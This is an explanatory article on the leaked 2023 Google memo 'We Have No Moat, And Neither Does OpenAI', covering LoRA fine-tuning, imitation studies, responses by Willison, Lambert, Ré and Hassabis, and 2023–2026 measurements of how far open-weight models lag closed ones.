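# "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI": the leaked Google memo of 2023 and how its forecast fared

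## The memo: how it leaked and what it predicted

On 4 May 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis published "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", an internal Google memo about competition in artificial intelligence. The memo's author, the Google engineer Luke Sernau, argued that language models anyone could download and modify were improving faster than those of Google and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and would eventually overtake them. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, which lets it write prose, answer questions or produce code.

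The "moat" in the title is the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that stops competitors from taking a company's customers. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) gives as examples patents, a well-known brand, the lower costs that come with size, and a high cost of entry for newcomers. Sernau claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had such an advantage in language models.

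### How the text became public

Sernau posted the memo on an internal Google system in early April 2023. Google employees shared it thousands of times over the next few weeks, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023). It then appeared on a public server on Discord, a chat platform, and SemiAnalysis obtained it there. In the preface to *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) wrote that an anonymous individual had shared the document and given permission to republish it. They said they had verified its authenticity and had changed only the formatting and removed links to internal pages. They attributed it to "a researcher within Google" without naming them. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion, and that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it.

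On the day of publication, the programmer and blogger Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the sourcing vague but thought the text looked real and that its analysis would stand on its own even if it were not. The next day Bloomberg named Sernau, a senior software engineer, as the memo's author. He did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and Google's spokesperson would not comment on the content. A couple of months later Roth, in *That Google memo about having 'no moat' in AI was real*, reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, disagreed with the memo, but by then nobody disputed that it was genuine.

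The memo closes with a timeline whose last entry is for 15 April, later than the reported date of posting. The main text was written "barely a month" after events at the beginning of March, which roughly fits early April. Sernau probably kept adding to the document after he first posted it, though neither Bloomberg nor SemiAnalysis explains the discrepancy. The timeline is inexact elsewhere too. It dates the release of Vicuna, a chatbot, to 19 March, but the web address the memo gives for Vicuna's announcement contains the date 30 March.

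### Open models, closed models and the LLaMA leak

Developers build a language model in two stages. First, they train a network on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This produces a base model, which can continue a piece of text but is not yet adapted to follow instructions. The second stage, fine-tuning, is further training that costs much less and adapts an existing model to a task or style, such as writing database queries or answering questions politely.

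A closed model is one that people can use only through its owner's product or paid interface. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it. Sernau called such models "open source", as many people do, but Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, points out that the laboratories typically release only the weights, without a clear description of the training data or the code that produced them. OpenAI published the weights of its first language model, GPT-1, then released GPT-2 in stages, citing concerns about misuse, and kept GPT-3 and its successors closed. Much of the industry did the same, and by early 2023 the most capable publicly available models, known as the frontier, were closed.

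On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of base models in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained them entirely on publicly available text, and for longer than was usual at those sizes. They reasoned that a smaller model takes more computing to train to a given standard but less to run. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of its size, and ran on a single graphics processor. The largest version was competitive on many tests with PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters. Even the 13-billion version took 135,168 processor-hours to train, or about fifteen years on one processor, and the 65-billion version took over a million processor-hours.

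Meta shared the weights case by case with approved researchers, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. After a week, on 3 March, somebody uploaded the weights to the forum 4chan as a torrent, a file that lets users copy data from one another, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. It was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The Bloomberg and Fortune articles on the memo date the leak to February, but Björkegren and the memo's own timeline agree with Computing. Meta did not deny the leak and sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies.

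The speed of what followed impressed Sernau. According to his timeline, Artem Andreenko had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a miniature hobbyist computer, by 12 March, though too slowly to be practical. The next day Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and Eric Wang published code that did the same training within hours on one consumer graphics card. On 18 March Georgi Gerganov ran LLaMA at a usable speed on a MacBook's ordinary processor by storing each weight in 4 bits. This reduces the size of 13 billion weights from 26 gigabytes, at the more common 16 bits each, to 6.5. By the end of the month another group had trained LLaMA in one hour to handle images as well as text.

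### LoRA, the technique behind the argument

Wang's code used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, and most of the memo's reasoning depends on how it works. A language model consists mainly of matrices, rectangular tables of weights, each of which multiplies a list of numbers from an earlier step. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, these lists are 5,120 numbers long, so a matrix that turns one such list into another has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26.2 million weights. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them.

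Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a paper from Microsoft, instead froze the original matrix W₀ and trained only a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

At rank 8, B has 5,120 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,120 columns. Their product has the same shape as W₀, so the two can be added. Training changes only the 2 × 5,120 × 8 = 81,920 numbers in A and B, 320 times fewer than the 26.2 million in W₀. At rank 1 the reduction would be a factor of 2,560, and it is greater for larger matrices, which is presumably what Sernau meant by a factor of "up to several thousand". B starts as all zeros, so the correction is zero and training begins from the unmodified model. Hu and colleagues mostly adapted just two matrices in each layer. For the 13-billion LLaMA, which has 40 layers, that is about 6.6 million trainable numbers, one for every 2,000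 in the model.

LoRA mainly saves memory, because training software keeps extra running figures only for the weights it adjusts, not for the frozen ones. When Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to GPT-3, memory use fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone who already has the base model can download such a file in moments and add it to the model. Sernau also saw a legal advantage, since people could share the small files without Meta's weights and so, he thought, without Meta's licence.

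The rank of a correction matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can shift the output, so a rank-8 correction can use only 8 out of 5,120. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a well-trained model needs very few directions, which would explain why so small a correction is enough. On a test of turning English questions into database queries, GPT-3 scored 73.8% when they retrained all 175 billion parameters. With LoRA, it scored 73.4% with 4.7 million trainable parameters and 74.0% with 37.7 million, differences within the noise. Even rank 1 did about as well as rank 64.

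*LoRA* notes in a footnote that a small rank should not be expected to work for every task. If the new task were in a different language from the original training text, retraining the whole model could certainly do better. *ScaLoRA* (2025) also starts from the observation that LoRA's restriction can make fine-tuning slower and less effective than full training. The LoRA results are therefore strong evidence that one can cheaply steer a capable model towards a particular task, but much weaker evidence that one can cheaply make it more capable in general.

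### Why many small updates were supposed to win

Sernau needed the stronger claim, and he based it on a property he called "stackable". One person trains a correction that makes the model follow instructions and merges it into the weights. Another starts from the result and adds dialogue, and someone else adds tool use. Each correction has a low rank, but their sum can have a higher rank. For example, a two-by-two matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere has rank 1, as does one with its only 1 in the bottom right, but their sum has rank 2.

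The rank of a sum of matrices can be as high as the sum of their ranks, so 640 corrections of rank 8 could add up to a full-rank change in one of LLaMA's 5,120-column matrices, which otherwise takes full training. The algebra is sound, and *ReLoRA* (2023), which came out two months after the leak, turned it into a training method. However, training a model from scratch this way first required a short period of conventional training. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) still describes recovering high-rank changes from low-rank pieces as a central challenge for training base models, though it reports that one low-rank method matched full training on a model of about a billion parameters.

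Another limitation is that rank measures only how many directions a change can take. Whether the model moves in useful directions depends on the data, and small datasets from a thousand contributors may not teach it what a full training run would.

A LoRA correction is a difference from one particular set of weights, so a company that trains a new base model from scratch discards every correction made to the old one, a point Willison also drew from the memo. If these corrections accumulate, the company loses more each time it starts over. When a new design made starting over unavoidable, Sernau recommended distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, to preserve as much of the old model's ability as possible.

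He estimated that an update cost about $100 for the most popular model sizes and took less than a day to train. At that price, the $10 million he associated with a large Google model would pay for 100,000 attempts. Nobody would have to coordinate them, and the good ones would spread. He argued that their cumulative effect would soon outweigh the disadvantage of starting from a smaller model. He also argued that Google's focus on its largest models was holding it back. He thought data would not be an obstacle, because many of these projects trained on small, carefully chosen datasets, often made by selecting the best answers from an existing model.

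Sernau summed this up in the memo's most memorable line, writing that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The comparison favors the outsiders because the $100 covers only the fine-tuning, while Meta paid for the fifteen processor-years used to train the base model. That base model was also much weaker than Google's. In the tests that Touvron and colleagues ran or collected, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 46.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, against 69.3% for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. On school mathematics problems, the scores were 17.8% and 56.5%. Sernau's argument required hundred-dollar updates to close gaps of that size. He believed they very nearly had, because three chatbots, Vicuna, Koala and Open Assistant, had given answers that came out close to those of ChatGPT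 or Google's Bard in side-by-side comparisons.

### The precedent of Stable Diffusion, and the advice to Google

Sernau also cited image generation as a precedent, comparing Stable Diffusion, which has open weights, with OpenAI's closed DALL-E. In his account, two advances helped outsiders work with both image and text models. LoRA reduced the computing needed for fine-tuning, and a separate advance in each field made good models small enough for outsiders to handle. Image models gained latent diffusion, the method Stable Diffusion uses. Text models benefited from a finding from DeepMind's Chinchilla model that, with a fixed amount of computing, a smaller model trained on more data does better than a larger one trained on less. Once a good open image model existed, people built interfaces, marketplaces and product integrations around it that DALL-E never had, and DALL-E became, in Sernau's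 words, "increasingly irrelevant".

He added that it remained to be seen whether the same would happen with language models. The analogy is also narrower than it looks, because he credited Stable Diffusion with dominance in "cultural impact", which a tool can achieve without producing better pictures than its rivals.

Sernau therefore advised Google to publish the weights of small versions of its own models. Google could not keep its methods secret, he wrote, because its researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them. Hobbyists could work with leaked weights under cover of personal use, which a corporation could not do. They also built for themselves, so they knew what they wanted. In his view, Meta was the one clear winner so far, because volunteers around the world were improving its architecture for free and it could put the results straight into its products.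 Google had already profited in the same way from Chrome and Android.

The memo makes five predictions, and some could be right even if others are wrong. It sets no dates and gives no test that would show it to be wrong.

1. Open models will eclipse closed ones. Sernau granted that Google's models still held "a slight edge in terms of quality", and said that open alternatives would eventually overtake OpenAI unless it changed its stance. One way to check this is the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching the same score. It should shrink to nothing, and open models should then reach new scores first.

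2. Cheap fine-tuning of small models is how they will do it. Sernau was thinking of models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. If open models caught up by way of huge training runs of their own, the first prediction would come true and this one would fail.

3. People will not pay for a restricted model when free, unrestricted ones are comparable in quality. This is a claim about customers, and it applies only where the quality really is comparable.

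4. Control over how people use these models is a fiction. Whatever limits Google or OpenAI impose, anyone with an unsanctioned purpose can pick up a freely available model instead.

5. Whoever owns the open ecosystem wins. Meta therefore gains most from the leak of its own model, and Google should publish weights too, even though it would have to give up some control in doing so.

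## Reactions in 2023 and a test of the memo's evidence

Sernau's belief that open models had nearly caught up was based on three chatbots, Vicuna, Koala and Open Assistant, which came out between 30 March and 15 April 2023. In each comparison with ChatGPT, a judge read two answers and scored them or chose the better one.

### Three comparisons with ChatGPT

Students and professors at Berkeley, Stanford and other universities made Vicuna by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how they tested it. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, write 80 questions in eight categories, including role play, estimation and programming. They then gave GPT-4 each question with two answers, one from Vicuna and one from another chatbot, and had it score both out of 10 for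 helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. In the comparison with ChatGPT, Vicuna scored a total of 638, which was 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

The memo contained a chart of these results, which Willison reproduced. It puts LLaMA-13B at 68% of ChatGPT's score, Alpaca-13B at 76%, Vicuna at 92% and Bard at 93%. However, the Vicuna team published no direct comparison of LLaMA, Alpaca or Bard with ChatGPT. The figures for those three match the result of multiplying each model's score relative to Vicuna by Vicuna's 92%. For example, LLaMA scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, which is 74%, and 74% of 92% is 68%. This method requires Vicuna's score to be stable across opponents, but Vicuna got 638 points against ChatGPT and 704 against Alpaca. That difference of 66 points is larger than the 55 points that separated Vicuna from ChatGPT.

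Adding up points also makes the gap look small. The original LLaMA, which had not been trained to follow instructions, still averaged 6.4 out of 10, so a score two thirds of ChatGPT's meant very little. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer to Vicuna's on 55% of the questions. The developers called their evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code, where they knew Vicuna was weak. Sernau himself called the method "suspect" in his timeline.

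He also added labels to the chart that put Alpaca two weeks after LLaMA and Vicuna one week after Alpaca. Both intervals were actually 17 days, since Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February, Stanford released Alpaca on 13 March and the Vicuna announcement came on 30 March. The apparent acceleration comes from the memo's wrong date for Vicuna.

Human judges compared Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley, with ChatGPT. In the memo that Patel and Ahmad published, Sernau reported that users preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time, and he concluded that real people could not tell the two apart. But the test measured which answer people liked, and people can tell two answers apart and still like them equally. Counting every tie in Koala's favor also overstates its performance. For example, if people preferred ChatGPT in 45% of cases, preferred Koala in 30%, and had no preference in 25%,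 Koala would win or tie 55% of the time, but ChatGPT would win or tie 70% of the time.

The closest result was Open Assistant's, at 48.3% against ChatGPT's 51.7%. According to The Decoder, volunteers made this comparison. Heise's *OpenAssistant* adds that the model was a fine-tuned version of Pythia-12B, an open base model unrelated to LLaMA, and that people probably preferred it partly because it censored less than ChatGPT. If ChatGPT refuses a request and the other chatbot attempts it, most people will choose the attempt, even from a weak model.

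Open Assistant differed from the other two projects in its training data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated most of a collection of 161,443 messages, so the project did not need to copy ChatGPT. The team's later tests were much less favorable than the preference result. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, ChatGPT solved 72% and a Pythia-12B version of Open Assistant solved 10%. A version built on Falcon-40B, a larger open base model, solved only 9%, although it was rated above ChatGPT (1192 to 1110) in a chess-style ranking based on the Vicuna team's work. On an average of seven standard tests of language understanding, Pythia-12B scored 60.33 before training on the volunteers' data and 60.28 afterward, while the Falcon models gained about two points.

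### Whether LoRA produced these models

The memo gives LoRA, an inexpensive fine-tuning method, much of the credit for this progress, but Vicuna's developers almost certainly retrained all 13 billion weights. They did not mention using LoRA, even in their list of memory-saving techniques, and their software split the model's weights across several processors. They trained Vicuna for a day on eight data-center processors, extending the training code for Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from an older OpenAI model. The LoRA version of Alpaca was a separate project by Eric Wang.

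Vicuna was cheap to train mostly because its developers rented spare cloud capacity at a discount, which cut the bill from around $1,000 to $300. It supports Sernau's claim that fine-tuning was affordable. But one team trained it in a single round, so it is no evidence that small corrections from many contributors add up to a better model, which his argument depended on.

### The imitation study

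Later in May 2023, Koala's own developers and one more Berkeley colleague published a much more careful test of near-parity, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They cited the leaked memo as an example of the growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage. They studied a form of distillation they called imitation, in which a weaker model is trained on the outputs of a stronger closed one.

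They fine-tuned three base models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ChatGPT's output. The models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. Most of the data came from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations. The data also included 27,000 responses from a published comparison of ChatGPT's answers with people's, and 10,000 examples from public chat channels. They varied the amount of data and the size of the base model separately so they could see which of the two mattered.

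Seventy-one paid crowd workers compared answers to 255 new requests without knowing which model had written each one. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, following the Vicuna team's procedure, and its ratings showed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more. These results alone would have supported the memo.

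They then ran tests with known right answers: the multiple-choice exam MMLU, HumanEval, and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Broad imitation of ChatGPT did not improve the models' scores on any of these tests, however much data they added, and some scores fell. For Natural Questions, they also tried a narrower imitation, training only on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated. ChatGPT scored 31% on this test, and the LLaMA models scored as follows.

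| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 17% | 20% |
| Broad imitation of ChatGPT | 10% | 15% |
| Imitation on short factual questions | 22% | 27% |

The narrow training cut the 11-point gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT by 7 points, while the broad training widened it by 5. Using a larger base model raised scores steadily across the tests.

The crowd workers missed this because the models had learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so only 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, the researchers asked about two methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a program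 by trial and error. Like ChatGPT, the imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject would have to look things up to notice that, and GPT-4 was apparently fooled in much the same way. The researchers had also removed programming requests from the human test because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, so the raters never saw one of the models' weakest areas.

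Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge and ability from its first, large training run, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on what it already has. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than the data for that first run, so they thought it unreasonable to expect it to make up the difference. They also warned that training a model to give answers it has no basis for may teach it to guess. They thought the best way to improve open models was to build better base models, either larger ones or ones with better training data.

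This is strong evidence against the memo's second prediction, that cheap fine-tuning of small models would close the gap. The researchers do not appear to have used LoRA, so their fine-tuning had a better chance of working than the memo's $100 updates. The success with factual questions slightly supports Sernau's plan, in which many people would each add one skill. But the drop after broad training shows that an update can damage one ability while improving another, and anyone combining hundreds of updates would have to prevent that. Gudibande and colleagues left open whether better training methods could do so.

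The study was limited to models with at most 13 billion parameters, which the researchers trained only to copy ChatGPT's answers. They did not try reinforcement learning with ChatGPT as the judge, which they thought might work better. They said a far larger and more varied set of outputs might be enough to match ChatGPT broadly, but they did not know whether collecting one was feasible. Their results also don't rule out open models catching up if somebody releases a strong enough base model.

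They also concluded that a company that trains a better base model can keep its advantage, because imitation does not reproduce it, while a company that fine-tunes somebody else's base model is much easier to copy. Sernau was therefore right that fine-tuning gave Google and OpenAI little protection, but both companies also had their own base models.

### How readers answered the memo

Willison was the most enthusiastic of the memo's prominent readers. On the day of the leak, in a live discussion published as Latent Space's *No Moat*, he called its argument very convincing. He especially liked the idea that a five-year-old open model, with layers of corrections from all over the world, might outperform a company's brand-new one. But he thought people had overrated the open models, and that none was quite as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

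He also doubted that a lack of data would hold anyone back. An open project called RedPajama had just released a copy of LLaMA's training data, which at 2.7 terabytes fits on a laptop. He thought the first training run mainly teaches a model how languages work, and the "real magic" comes from fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples. Three weeks later, Gudibande and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Fine-tuning made the models far better at following instructions, which is probably what impressed Willison when he used them, but it added little or no knowledge.

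Others in the same discussion pointed to advantages unrelated to a model's quality. One of the hosts, Alessio Fanelli, said that even if the best model were free, few organizations could get enough processors to run it for many users. Another host could not see why Google was panicking when it already had people's email, calendars and documents. The guest Travis Fischer countered that customers can switch between language models at almost no cost, so the models will become interchangeable and their prices will fall.

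*No Moat* also reports an objection from Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Mostaque strongly supported open models, and Stable Diffusion was the memo's main precedent, yet he held that closed models would always outperform open ones. A closed company can add its own unpublished work to whatever open developers publish, and they have no access to that work. This is a serious problem for Sernau's argument that the speed of open development threatens Google, because Google could also use LoRA and the volunteers' datasets, as the memo itself recommended. The objection assumes that the closed company's additions are useful and that licenses let it use the open work.

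Christopher Ré, a computer scientist at Stanford, agreed with half of the memo. Writing for his laboratory, Hazy Research (2023), he said that big technology companies' technical moats were eroding and that people had perhaps overstated them to begin with. But he thought the companies' business and resource moats "aren't going anywhere". He used ChatGPT regularly but knew few people who searched with Bing, although Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into it. Google kept its users in search even when a competitor had a better language model. Ré thought what mattered was who could deliver something people wanted.

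Ré had a stake in the debate, since his group had contributed to RedPajama and other open projects. But he supported the memo's advice to Google with a good historical example. Google's TensorFlow, a toolkit for building neural networks, looked unbeatable when it came out, then lost much of its following to Meta's PyTorch. Ré attributed this to PyTorch's openness and its developers' habit of listening to researchers. TensorFlow was also open source, so publishing the code had not been enough for Google to keep the ecosystem.

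Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the open-model host Hugging Face, wrote the most detailed rebuttal, *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*, in Interconnects. He wanted open models to win, agreed with Sernau about LoRA and the value of good data, and did not consider the models themselves a moat. But he thought recent progress in open models came mainly from one better base model, LLaMA, and that the later stages of training would be harder to copy.

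The stage he had in mind was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns their preferences and is then used to train the first. By his rule of thumb, this takes at least 100,000 comparisons, and the fine-tuning before it takes at least 10,000 written answers. The requests have to resemble what real users ask for, and he and his colleagues found at most half of the requests useful in public collections such as ShareGPT's. He guessed that Google and OpenAI might each receive 100,000 requests a day, and the companies could also see how users reacted. More users would give them better data, which would improve the product and attract more users. He had a high opinion of Open Assistant's data, but doubted that open data would reach even 75% of the quality of the companies' own.

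Lambert's other moat was user habit. He thought a new product had to be about ten times better before the average user would switch, and that "ChatGPT" was already becoming the ordinary word for talking to an AI. Sernau had claimed that people will not pay for a restricted model when a free one is as good, and Lambert replied that ChatGPT and Bard were free. That answers the claim for people who chat with them, but not for businesses that pay to build a closed model into their own software. Those businesses have less of a habit to break and more reason to compare prices.

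Lambert also pointed out that the open models Sernau admired were trained largely on the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sernau wrote in the memo that Google needed the open developers more than they needed Google. Lambert thought the open developers were the more dependent side, and in Vicuna's case he was plainly right.

Hassabis gave Google's answer in July, when Nilay Patel (2023) asked him about the memo in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder. He had not read the memo in detail, and described it as the kind of opinion that Google's engineers often write down. He rejected its conclusions because Google's researchers had produced many of the field's main breakthroughs over the previous decade, and he was confident that they would continue to. He also worried that people who could not build a powerful model themselves could adapt a published one for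 malicious purposes.

Google's past breakthroughs are weaker evidence than they seem, because Google had published many of them and its competitors had built on them. Earlier in the interview, Hassabis said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had language models of roughly the same ability when ChatGPT came out, which fits Sernau's view that Google had no secret technique. Hassabis was making a claim about the future, and he admitted that nobody knew whether larger versions of existing systems would be enough or new ideas would be needed. He said Google had the resources to pursue both, which most open developers did not.

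### What each position implied

Each of these positions has consequences that later events can confirm or contradict.

| Reader | What should happen if the reader is right |
|---|---|
| Willison | Older open models with many layers of fine-tuning outperform newly trained large ones. |
| Gudibande and colleagues | Open models advance mainly when somebody releases a better base model. |
| Mostaque, in Latent Space | Open models may come close, but the best closed model is always ahead. |
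| Ré, for Hazy Research | Open models become about as good as closed ones, and the big companies keep their customers anyway. |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | Data from users keeps closed chatbots ahead, and most people stay with ChatGPT even when something somewhat better is available. |
| Hassabis, to Patel | Google keeps making breakthroughs that open developers do not match, and has growing safety reasons to withhold its strongest models. |

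Ré and Lambert both expected the big companies to keep their users, so that outcome alone would not show which of them was right. If open models matched closed ones without access to comparable user data, Lambert would be wrong about data but could still be right about habit. If businesses kept paying for closed models after open ones had become comparable in quality, that would be evidence against the memo's third prediction. High revenue at OpenAI or Google would not test that prediction if open models never became comparable.

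## The gap between open and closed models, 2023 to 2026

In August 2026 SemiAnalysis, which had published the memo, measured how quickly open models were catching up with closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) splits the years since ChatGPT into three eras and uses a separate set of tests for each, because a test stops separating the best models once they all do well on it. It sets the era's best result on each test to 100, scores the other models relative to that result, and averages the scores.

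### Three rounds of catching up

The first era's tests covered school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 with up to 70 billion parameters, scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. That December, DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 94.1, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's newer GPT-4o. The gap narrowed partly because OpenAI, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, had spent the period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster but not much smarter.

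In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It started 12.1 points behind, compared with 35.8 for Llama 2. An updated R1 closed that gap in May, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out.

The third era's tests are for agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as repairing software. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months.

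Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with each era, from roughly 17 months to 8.5 and then 4.8. The trend has only three points, and the last depends on which model is chosen to begin the third era. They chose Opus 4.5 because most experts consider it the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 did better on their tests. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the time fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third.

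The study also compares open models with a fixed target, even as newer models surpass that target. When Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 was already 16 months old. The study therefore shows how fast open developers match a breakthrough, but it is a poor guide to how far behind they are on a given day.

### How to compute a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and counted the days since.

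Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and by 3 December it was 93 days. If the next open model arrived 100 days after K3.1 Pro and also started 64 days behind, the average lag over those 100 days would be 64 + 100/2 = 114 days. Customers who did not need the weights waited only 52 days, because Moonshot had sold access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October.

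Raschka gives the following lags as of the day each open model's weights came out. For the first three, the closed model listed is the one whose release date matches the lag.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag | First closed model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
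| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

Sernau's first prediction implies these numbers should fall to zero, but they don't. Ergo trails by more than the others partly because it was the best open model in America but not in the world.

The measured lag depends heavily on the tests used. R1 matched o1-preview on Raschka's index in January 2025, a lag of 130 days. It was 12.1 points behind on the SemiAnalysis tests, however, and caught up only with its May update, a lag of 8.5 months. Kimi K3's position also varied. It outscored Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, on the SemiAnalysis tests but only matched April's GPT-5.5 on Raschka's index.

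### Why other estimates differ

The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that open models had trailed closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months. This is weak evidence that the gap widened, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the method had changed from averaging over score levels to averaging over days.

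The 2026 figure also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the repetitions. This avoids mistaking noise for a real gap, but it favors the open model. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

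The rules also treat ties differently. Suppose an open model equals the best closed model, which came out 71 days earlier. The lag is 71 days under Raschka's rule, because a closed model reached that level first, but zero under Epoch's, because no closed model is better. This helps explain why Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B as level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. On Epoch's index, open models came closest to fulfilling the first prediction during those seven weeks.

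Government testers have found longer lags. In April 2026, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind closed models. CAISI was evaluating one model, while Epoch used whichever open model scored highest each day. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. That six-month lag matches the one in the SemiAnalysis study.

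### What the scores leave out

A developer can raise a model's score on a public benchmark more than its general ability by training it on exercises that closely resemble the benchmark. When Amazon (2026) released Ergo, it also published results on software tasks that it had taken from its own businesses and kept out of training. The percentages below are for those tasks and for DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark.

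| Model | DeepSWE (public) | Amazon's software tasks (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 80.8 |

Amazon chose the private tasks and wants Ergo to beat other open models, so the order of the two open models proves little. That motive does not explain why both trail the closed models, since Amazon's own model is 20 points behind Opus 5.5. Epoch AI also reports that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and suspects that their developers train harder for the public ones. Staff at SemiAnalysis preferred Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, despite K3's higher score.

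Votes have the same weakness as Koala's 2023 evaluation. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline partly on Kimi K3 beating Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, where people vote for the result they prefer. Front-end code produces the part of a website that users see, so voters probably give a lot of weight to looks. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that open models were about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs.

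All these comparisons omit closed models that companies have finished but not released. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable 5. Adding those 114 days to Ergo's 175-day public lag gives 289 days, which somewhat overstates the gap because Amazon must also have finished Ergo before publishing it. Only released models matter to a customer choosing one, but the public lag understates the lead of closed developers in research.

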